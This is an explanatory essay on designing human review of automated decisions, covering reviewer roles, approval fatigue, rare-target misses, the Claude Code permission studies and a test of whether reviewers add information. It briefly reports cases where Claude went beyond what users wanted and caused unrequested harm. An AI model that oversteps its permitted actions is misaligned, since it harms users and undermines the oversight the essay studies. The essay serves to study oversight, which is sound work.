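# Designing human review of automated decisions for rare, high-stakes cases

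## What human review of automated decisions involves

Software now decides, or helps decide, who receives a benefit, which payments look like fraud and which scans need a second reading. Where a mistake could hurt someone, organisations usually assign a person to check the result. That person holds a review role, which means they can approve, change, stop or reverse what an automated system decides or does. Researchers and regulators mostly call this activity human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so oversight can fail even when the reviewer is present, qualified and busy.

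Two offices in one city government could both truthfully tell an auditor that a human reviews their automated decisions, yet do very different work. In the first, a clerk releases about 500 payments a day that software has prepared, nearly all of them correct. In the second, a panel meets every Thursday to settle three disputed housing cases. In one case, the software has counted a tenant's brother as a resident and cut her benefit. She says he only sleeps there at weekends, and the documents are consistent with either account. Shorter shifts and a better screen might help the clerk a lot but would do little for the panel. The panel reads the whole file and argues about it, and doing that for every payment would bring the city's payments to a halt.

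### The forms a review role takes

The clerk approves actions before they happen. The panel hears an appeal when the tenant objects to a decision already in force. It also decides cases the software refers because its rules don't cover them, and these have no earlier ruling to uphold or overturn. Other reviewers triage alerts. When software raises an alarm, an analyst works out whether anything is wrong, how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Others watch a running system, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, and step in when something looks wrong.

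*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gave a similar list and added two choices that apply across the list. A reviewer may see every output or only a sample, and review may happen always or only when an affected person asks for it. When review happens only on request, the panel sees only the mistakes that somebody noticed, understood and had the energy to contest.

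Review can also cover the system as a whole rather than a single case. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Only the radiologist can help the current patient, while the other two protect later patients.

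### A necessary link or an outside intervention

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. These terms are common but used loosely. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as "in the loop", including people whom others would call "on the loop".

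In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by causal role rather than position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

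A simple way to identify a reviewer's role is to ask what happens when the reviewer is absent. If payments pile up until a clerk returns to approve them, the clerk is a gate. If each payment goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it, the clerk is a switch, and payments go out even when nobody is at the desk. The screen, the software and the clerk can be the same in both cases. Baum and Laux find this break between levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object. The scale treats this step as one more increment of machine authority, but the reviewer's silence, which blocked the action at level five, now allows it. The temptations also differ. A gatekeeper with a backlog has a reason to approve cases too readily, while someone at a switch can miss an error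 by doing nothing.

The label applies to each decision separately, so one person can have several roles. The driver of an autonomous car may have to confirm each lane change (a gate) and be free to override the car's choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for either, but someone can set its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux treat as outside control exercised in advance. They also include people who read the logs each week and adjust the system, because this changes future decisions even if it cannot correct past ones. Appeals do not fit the scheme neatly. The appeal panel is outside the original decision, but it often acts after the benefit has stopped, and it reverses that decision instead of adjusting later ones.

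Staff may fail to review automated decisions whether they must approve each one or only have the power to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example of each. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff formally responsible for validating automated debt notices processed many of them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, job centre advisers could override a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, but they had heavy workloads, little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. Baum and Laux read the EU's data protection law as requiring human approval and its AI Act as requiring the power to override. They think a reviewer who is well prepared to override decisions may protect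 people better than one who approves them perfunctorily.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues' main criticism is that policymakers who require a human reviewer rarely say what the reviewer is for. They list nine possible purposes and acknowledge that not all of them are admirable.

Correction is the most familiar role of human review. The reviewer may catch factual errors, adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case, or counteract a bias. For example, a risk calculator for surgery may reasonably assume that blood transfusions are available, but a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can allow for the exception. Factual errors can do serious harm when nobody catches them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved. A later audit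 found that 93 per cent of the system's determinations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44 per cent were wrong. The cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't show that review halved the error rate, and 44 per cent is still too high for the process to count as a success for review.

A human in a resilience role takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. A human in a justificatory role gives reasons for a decision, so that the person affected can accept or contest it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The dignitary argument is that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats that person as an object. In the strong form of this argument, the mere presence of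 a human is enough to solve the problem. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more palatable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as listening or hearing a challenge.

Some reviewers are there to bear responsibility. That can be fair if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. Other reviewers are there to slow the process down (a "friction" role), as when a regulator requires a human to approve each high-frequency trade. The remaining purposes are to show that somebody has done something about automation (a "stand-in" role), to preserve a job (a "warm body" role) and to help people use the system (an "interface" role).

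One post can serve several of these purposes at once, but each has different requirements. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached its output, but doesn't need the power to change it. A reviewer who is there to absorb liability only needs to be present. For example, a city's housing panel could give tenants a courteous, unhurried hearing but have no authority over the amount of the benefit. A tenant might feel respected but would still be short of money. A clerk who releases 500 payments a day, by contrast, may stop some bad ones but can't explain each payment to the person who receives it.

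Leaving the purposes of human review unstated is particularly harmful. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to argue that they catch errors. While that argument goes unexamined, nobody asks whether a better algorithm would catch more. The right mix of purposes also varies with the subject of the decision. A defendant awaiting sentencing may have a claim to a human decision even if the algorithm predicts reoffending better than the judge, but no such claim arises when the target is an incoming missile.

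### The trouble with dividing tasks by who is better at what

Crootof and colleagues call it a trap to design a review role by listing what people and machines each do well and dividing the work accordingly. They accept that such lists contain some truth, but object that a person and a machine working together form a new system with faults of its own, which the lists don't predict. Paul Fitts drew up an early list of this kind in 1951 for air traffic control, assigning repetitive tasks to machines and improvisation to people. Engineers later nicknamed the method MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

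In 2017 the captain of the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, whose new navigation system had proved prone to errors, put it in manual mode. This was sensible by the logic of the lists. He did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer steering control without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither of two helmsmen saw that the wrong one was steering. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Humans and computers can work well together, as they did in the chess teams that for some years beat both humans and computers playing alone. But whether a given pairing works depends on how the two interact, which nobody can determine by comparing them separately.

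### Volume, stakes and decision-richness

The clerk and the panel differ in volume, stakes and decision-richness. Volume is the number of cases a reviewer handles in a given time. Stakes are the harm a wrong outcome does, including how hard it is to undo. Decision-richness is how much there is to decide. A decision-rich case has several defensible outcomes, and the choice between them depends on context, evidence and values.

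Case volume, stakes and the need for deliberation vary independently. Breast screening has high volume and high stakes, but for most scans, whether a tumour is present is a question of fact. An engineer who confirms twice a year that a tank is empty before an automatic purge has almost no volume, grave stakes and nothing to deliberate about. A library committee that hears two complaints a year about rejected book donations has plenty to deliberate about but very little at stake.

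Stakes mainly affect how much care a review deserves. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. Decision-richness affects how the reviewer uses the time. In an earlier EDPS example, checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a driving offence.

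In decision-rich cases, it can be hard to say what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which counts as a sign of unfairness under the standard the provider set. The reviewer or a supervisor often has to decide whether the difference is actually unfair, given the small numbers and the particular candidates. A high-stakes case with a clear answer may need only a reliable check. A decision-rich case leaves more room for human judgement, but does not ensure that the judgement is good.

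### Counting what a reviewer does

Suppose the clerk handles 10,000 payments in a month, 100 of them are wrong, and the right payment goes out whenever the clerk stops a wrong one.

| | Software was wrong | Software was right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clerk changes the payment | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Clerk lets it through | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly errors or dangers, here 1 per cent. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer stops, here 60 per cent. A false override is a change to a correct output. The clerk made 198 false overrides, changing 2 per cent of the correct payments.

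Without review, the city would have made 100 wrong payments. With review, it makes 238, made up of 40 errors the clerk missed and 198 correct payments the clerk wrongly changed. Fewer than one in four of the clerk's changes was justified. Because the base rate of errors is low, with correct payments outnumbering wrong ones by 99 to 1, even a small rate of false overrides adds more errors than the clerk corrects. If 20 per cent of payments were wrong and the clerk's two rates stayed the same, review would reduce errors from 2,000 to 960.

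Counting errors equally may be unfair to the clerk, since a payment to a fraudster can cost far more than a delay to an honest supplier. Leaving salaries aside, review reduces total harm when

*b* × *c* × *M* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *K*

where *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate, *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns, *M* the harm of a missed error and *K* the harm of a false override. With the figures in the table, a missed error has to do more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false override before the clerk is worth having.

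The catch rate and false overrides also tend to rise and fall together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, which in psychology means picking out a faint signal from noise. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will usually catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. Improving one without worsening the other requires better evidence or more skill.

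The same table is much harder to complete for the panel, because someone has to decide which of the software's rulings were wrong, and reasonable people disagree about the tenant's brother. The panel also sees few cases, about 150 a year at three a week. If 30 of those rulings were wrong, a catch rate of 60 per cent would differ from one of 50 per cent by only three cases.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, can affect both offices. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were affected too. Reviewers are biased when they agree without checking, not simply when they agree often, since a good system gives them reason to. In the table, automation bias moves cases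 from the upper row to the lower one in both columns, so false overrides fall along with catches. A clerk who has stopped checking can therefore have much the same approval record as one whose software has become very good.

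## Why people miss errors when they approve many routine actions

A clerk who is new to approving payments reads the first few dozen closely. Nearly all of them are correct, so the clerk finds nothing to act on. Approving a payment takes one click, while querying one means writing a note, delaying a supplier's payment and quite possibly being wrong. With hundreds still waiting, the clerk starts to check only the name and the amount. Nothing bad follows, because nearly all the payments are correct anyway. If a bad one does go out, the auditor's letter arrives months later and probably goes to someone else, so the clerk gets no sign when approving it that anything was wrong.

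Even a conscientious person gradually learns that careful checking is seldom rewarded when errors are rare, approvals have no visible consequence, time is short and nobody reports misses back. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about an AI tool for programmers, calls the result "approval fatigue". After enough approvals, people stop looking closely at what they approve. Psychologists have studied these conditions for much longer, mostly in people who search pictures or watch dials.

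### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in cluttered displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the displays did. The researchers thought that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers led people to give up each search sooner.

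Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often noticed the target only after pressing the wrong key. Their 20 volunteers looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. When tools appeared in 50, 10 and 2 per cent of displays, volunteers who could not change an answer missed 10, 19 and 31 per cent of them, respectively. Volunteers who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4, 10 and 10 per cent. Volunteers also answered about a quarter of a second faster on the displays leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a successful detection.

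Giving reviewers a short period to take back an approval takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. But it only helps with errors the reviewer notices, so it doesn't help when someone approves a payment without reading it.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied much to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and are unlikely to miss tumours through hasty key presses. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a hospital practice. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The practice missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases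 in a laboratory, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

Evans and her colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The false positive rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20 per cent compared with 27 per cent in the laboratory, though chance could explain that difference. If the difference is real, fewer detections and fewer false alarms together would suggest that the radiologists were more reluctant to call something abnormal in the clinic.

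People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare, even if targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Reviewers in a payments office could see fraud every day and still miss a type that turns up twice a year.

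Researchers still dispute why rarity has this effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for one group and 50 per cent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most analyses the target's rarity added little to the researchers' predictions once they accounted for wandering. They do not attribute the whole effect to wandering, because competing statistical models often fitted almost equally well. They also measured wandering but did not manipulate it, which weakens the case that it caused the misses.

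### Remedies that sound better than they work

There is little good evidence that making reviewers wait, for example by disabling the "approve" button for five seconds, prevents these errors. In a survey of past attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that a forced delay failed to remove it. Eye-tracking feedback that showed people which parts of the display they had not looked at didn't help either. Filming people improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets. Adding a second searcher had mixed results.

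More frequent targets help. Becker's group tested 102 students, again with a T among Ls. When they mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones, or inserted a block of 50 in which half contained a T, the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback was not essential. The benefit was greatest for targets that resembled the extra ones. Seeded cases could have the same effect in a real queue, but a reviewer who practises on duplicate invoices may get no better at spotting a forged supplier. False alarms may also increase. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they rose when Wolfe and colleagues used bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

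### Long watches

Reviewers also get worse as a shift goes on. According to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, the Royal Air Force noticed this in its radar operators during the Second World War. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reproduced it with a blank clock face whose pointer moved in small equal steps. Volunteers watched for two hours and responded whenever the pointer took a double step. Their performance dropped after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review of the research since then, notes that Mackworth could reduce or prevent the drop with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, which suggests that the reminder emails many organisations rely on after a missed error may not help.

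The decline is well established, but it is unclear what changes in the watcher. A tired watcher may become worse at telling targets from everything else, may demand stronger evidence before responding, or may stop attending for stretches. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a substantial average loss of discrimination, 0.71 relative to the normal variation in scores. Critics replied that watchers in many modern experiments raise almost no false alarms to begin with. If these watchers grow more cautious about responding, their detections fall but their false alarms barely can, and the standard calculation then shows a loss of discrimination that may not have happened. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for lapses in attention, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost discrimination. Klein and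 Feltmate don't expect any single explanation to cover every case.

The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. Breaks should help with lapses in attention, and a clearer screen should help if reviewers can no longer tell good cases from bad, but neither does much for a reviewer who has learned to expect few errors. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies in which watchers seemed to start out expecting too many targets and then respond less often to match the true rate. If so, some of the decline comes from experience and would also appear in a rested reviewer who knows the queue well.

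### The Claude Code permission data

Unlike finding a T, approving a computer command requires the reviewer to work out what the command would do, and dangerous commands don't look alike. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode it asks for permission before many actions, and a user may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

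The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. An AI model that automatically blocks risky actions stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The model stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the model allowed. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

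The 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who stops only dangerous actions approves 99.95 per cent of all actions. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The main evidence that people have stopped reading the prompts is the experiment.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and may have assumed that nothing there could really break. A developer who knows which database holds the customer records has more reason to look at a command and a better chance of understanding it. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger, but developers would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check.

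The size of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is also uncertain, although a fall fits the vigilance research. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people at different points, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show it. People who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

Anthropic had a clear interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the automated check the default. That change also lets Claude work for longer without interruption. The company doesn't say how the dangerous commands were chosen, and choosing ones close to what the check was built to block would inflate its score. Nor does it give false-alarm rates for either side of the experiment, though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In an earlier engineering account, Anthropic reported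 trying the check on 10,000 real actions by its own staff. The check blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones, so it doesn't get its high score by blocking everything. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though that is a small sample.

A second comparison, from real use, is less convincing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged trivial incidents more often in one mode, the percentages would differ even if the modes were equally safe.

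My reading of these caveats would be too generous to the human reviewers if it stopped there.

Testers stopped six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The contrast between prompts and plans suggests a cause but does not isolate one. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another library or want the work done in a different order, not because they noticed a danger. Plans are also fewer than prompts, describe the work in readable prose, and offer a real choice between approaches. People who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with. Separating these causes would require varying them one at a time, for example by giving some users a handful of commands a day with plain descriptions and others many short plans. The 39 per cent figure does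 show that users of the same product will push back when they have an opinion about what they are reviewing.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers call the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". That advice is sensible but hard to follow if the prompt for a high-stakes change comes after sixty others that afternoon and looks like them.

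### A queue with five dangers in it

If one reviewer has a 40-hour week to review 10,000 actions, each action gets 14.4 seconds. If five of those actions are dangerous, the reviewer sees about one dangerous action a day. The table compares an alert reviewer, a reviewer who has largely stopped reading, and an automated check. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that each one stops.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Dangers stopped | Safe actions stopped | Alarms that are real |
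|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert reviewer | 80% | 1% | 4 | 100 | 1 in 26 |
| Habituated reviewer | 14% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 10 | 1 in 15 |
| Automated check | 83% | 0.4% | 4.2 | 40 | 1 in 11 |

The alert reviewer's rates and the habituated reviewer's false-alarm rate are invented. The 14 per cent figure comes from the tester study, and the check's rates come from Anthropic's earlier measurements, which may not hold for another queue.

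Even an alert reviewer raises 25 false alarms for each real danger. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the 104 alarms take more than 17 hours of a 40-hour week, leaving about eight seconds to read each of the 10,000 actions. If reading an action properly takes two minutes, reading them all takes 333 hours a week, which would require more than eight full-time reviewers. If the reviewer sees only the roughly 44 actions that the check flags, each can get 54 minutes, but nobody will look at the dangers the check missed.

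Low base rates also change what counts as a sensible decision. Let *L* be how many times more often a warning sign appears in dangerous actions than in safe ones. With *b* again as the base rate, and *M* and *K* as the harms of a miss and a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when

*L* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*K* / *M*)

In this queue, (1 − *b*) / *b* is 1,999. Suppose a command deletes a folder, and such deletions are 50 times as common among dangerous actions as among safe ones. The chance that this command is dangerous is only about 2.4 per cent, so stopping it makes sense only if a missed danger (*M*) does more than 40 times as much harm as a needless stop (*K*). Losing a customer database could easily do that much harm. But the reviewer notices *K* at every interruption and may never hear about *M*, so the threshold they use in practice is likely to rise over time. Evans and colleagues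 make the related point that, in screening, reluctance to report rare things is usually sensible but becomes a problem when the rare thing is a cancer.

### Signs that review has become routine approval

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are reading the cases, but if the rate stays the same when the risk changes, they probably aren't. Reviewers who read the cases should object more often to a payment to a new overseas account than to the monthly electricity bill, and more often in the week after a faulty software update.

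Time per case shows whether a reviewer is paying attention mainly at the extremes. For example, two seconds is too short for anyone to assess a forty-line command. A long pause proves little, because volunteers in a study by Dewis and colleagues took slightly longer over displays with no target when they let their minds wander. Comparing how often the reviewer objects at the start and end of a shift is often more useful. If similar cases arrive all day but objections stop by mid-afternoon, a change in the reviewer explains the drop.

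Workarounds, which let people avoid reviewing each action, are easier to see. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Office equivalents include a "select all" button, a shared login for approvals, or a colleague who approves everything in the queue for everyone at the end of the day.

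A manager can also ask reviewers about the last error they missed and how they found out. If nobody can name one, the software may make few errors, or reviewers may never hear about the errors they approved. Checking a few dozen old approvals against what later happened would help show which is true.

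## Testing whether reviewers add information the system lacks

A reviewer can give every case full attention and still not improve the decisions. Suppose the city cuts the payment clerk's load to 40 payments a day, but the clerk sees only the invoices and supplier records that the software has already processed. Unless the clerk interprets these better than the software does, most of the clerk's changes will be false overrides. The housing panel is more likely to improve decisions because tenants can tell it things that are not in their files, though it may believe the wrong tenants. An organisation can test whether reviewers would help before it creates a review role, if it has old cases in which people gave a judgement and the right answer later became known.

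The check should establish whether a person's judgement adds information about the right answer beyond what the system's inputs or output already contain.

### Why accuracy is the wrong comparison

Suppose 100 tenants have files that look identical to the software, each showing a second adult at the address. In 30 cases that adult lives elsewhere, so the tenant should keep her full benefit. The software cuts the benefit in all 100 cases and is right 70 times. A housing officer phones each tenant and decides which ones to believe.

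| | Second adult lives elsewhere | Second adult lives there | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officer believes the tenant | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Officer doubts the tenant | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The officer is right in 64 cases, six fewer than the software. But of the tenants she believes, 45 per cent are telling the truth, compared with 7.5 per cent of those she doubts. The software cannot separate these groups because their files are the same. Her phone calls produce information the software lacks, even though she is too ready to believe people.

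*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a simple model. An outcome depends on *X*, which both an expert and an algorithm can observe, and on *U*, which only the expert can observe. The algorithm estimates the effect of *X* precisely. The expert registers only whether *X* and *U* are high or low, and adds some random error. Under some ordinary conditions, the algorithm predicts much better, even after the expert's predictions are rescaled to remove any consistent bias. But the expert's predictions contain information about *U* that no algorithm limited to *X* could reproduce.

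A person who outperforms the system also doesn't necessarily have information it lacks. An experienced clerk may beat software by making better use of the same invoices, in which case better software would match the clerk. People also notice things that have no bearing on the decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the courts, distinguishes relevant facts that only a judge observes from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. Both can make a judge disagree with an algorithm, but noise makes the judge less accurate.

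### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur and colleagues call their procedure ExpertTest. It starts from the assumption (the null hypothesis) that the expert adds nothing:

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

Here *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is the expert's judgement, *X* is the set of inputs available to the system, and ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, once we know the inputs, the expert's judgement doesn't help us predict the outcome. If so, then when two cases have the same inputs, only luck decides which of them got the better-fitting judgement, and exchanging the two judgements should do no harm on average. The test has four steps:

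1. Pair past cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Measure the experts' loss on these cases, for instance the number of wrong decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, exchange the two judgements if it lands heads, and measure the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real judgements almost always beat the shuffled ones, reject the assumption that the expert adds nothing.

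With yes-or-no decisions, exchanging the officer's decisions on a pair of tenants changes the result only if she believed one and doubted the other, and just one of them was telling the truth. Many pairs don't meet both conditions.

The researchers tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide which patients to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, combines nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned within 30 days.

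The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients, though only about 42 per cent turned out to need admission, and their decisions were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and would have caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent. A cut-off of 7 would have raised accuracy to 79 per cent but sent home more than a quarter of those patients. A hospital that considered only accuracy might have preferred the score to the doctors' judgment.

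ExpertTest gave a different picture:

| Pairs compared | Swaps that made decisions worse | Swaps that made decisions better | Chance of so strong a result if doctors added nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.1% |

In all of these runs, the two patients in each pair had identical values on all nine inputs. In the run with 1,000 pairs, a swap mattered in 44. If the doctors had added nothing, about 22 of those swaps should have made decisions worse, but 42 did. The doctors must have been using something outside the nine inputs. They may have considered blood-thinning medication, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include it, and the patient's record may not either, but a doctor can ask about it.

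The evidence that the doctors had information the system lacked is very strong, but it improved their decisions only modestly. They made about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients than random swapping would have, a difference of 2 percentage points. They may have known more, since people who admit nearly everyone have few chances to show what they know. An organisation running the test could ask reviewers for a probability as well as a verdict, to capture distinctions too small to change the verdict.

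Small operations face the same problem as the run with 100 pairs, where a result of five to one looks promising but could easily be luck. The housing panel hears about 150 cases a year, which makes 75 pairs at most, and few of them would match closely. It would have to pool cases from several years or cities. Knowledge that matters only in rare cases is even harder to detect. Psychologists speak of "broken leg" cases, in which one unusual fact overturns a good prediction, as when someone who goes to the cinema every week breaks a leg. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes such cases as relatively uncommon. A negative result from a small sample is weak evidence that reviewers add nothing, because the sample may not contain any such cases.

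### What the test cannot settle

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how a decision affects the outcome. A specialist may be more willing to operate on a bleeding patient who is already in a hospital bed, and the operation then makes the admission look justified. The hospitals reduced this problem by having specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, decide on treatment, but it would be severe wherever one person makes both decisions.

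Matching also becomes impractical when the system has many inputs, since no two housing files with letters and interview notes are alike. The researchers' framework allows matching on the system's output instead, which is much easier. A positive result then shows that the reviewer improves on that output, but the improvement could come from new facts or from a better reading of the same file. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) uses a method between these two, grouping cases that no model in a chosen class can tell apart and then checking whether human judgement can.

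Even clear evidence that reviewers know facts the system lacks doesn't show that a person should keep making the decision. If the doctors do better because they ask about blood thinners, the hospital could add that question to the score. The case for a reviewer is stronger when nobody can list the useful facts in advance, or when someone has to go and find them.

The test also needs a right answer, and a case that requires value judgements may not have one. An investigator could establish where the tenant's brother sleeps during the week, but whether regular weekend stays should count as living there is partly a question of policy and fairness. Using a second panel's ruling as the right answer would only measure how often panels agree. The city can test the panel's findings of fact, but it has to defend the panel's value judgements by argument.

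### What the information is worth

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) distinguishes extra predictive information from information that changes the best action. If a wrongful cut and a wrongful payment do equal harm, the housing officer's information is predictive but does not change the best action. The city should cut the benefit even of tenants she believes, because 55 per cent of them do have a second adult at home.

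Suppose a wrongful cut does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment. Cutting all 100 benefits causes 30 wrongful cuts, or 60 units of harm. Following the officer causes 3 wrongful cuts and 33 wrongful payments, or 39 units, so her judgement saves 21. With these figures, her judgement is useful whenever a wrongful cut is between about 1.2 and 12.3 times as harmful as a wrongful payment. Below that range the city should cut every benefit, and above it the city should pay everyone, regardless of her judgement.

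To put this generally, let *v*(*S*) be the largest average reduction in harm that a decision-maker could get by making the best use of a signal *S*. If *A* is the system's output and *H* is the human judgement, the marginal value of the human judgement is

*v*(*H* | *A*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*)

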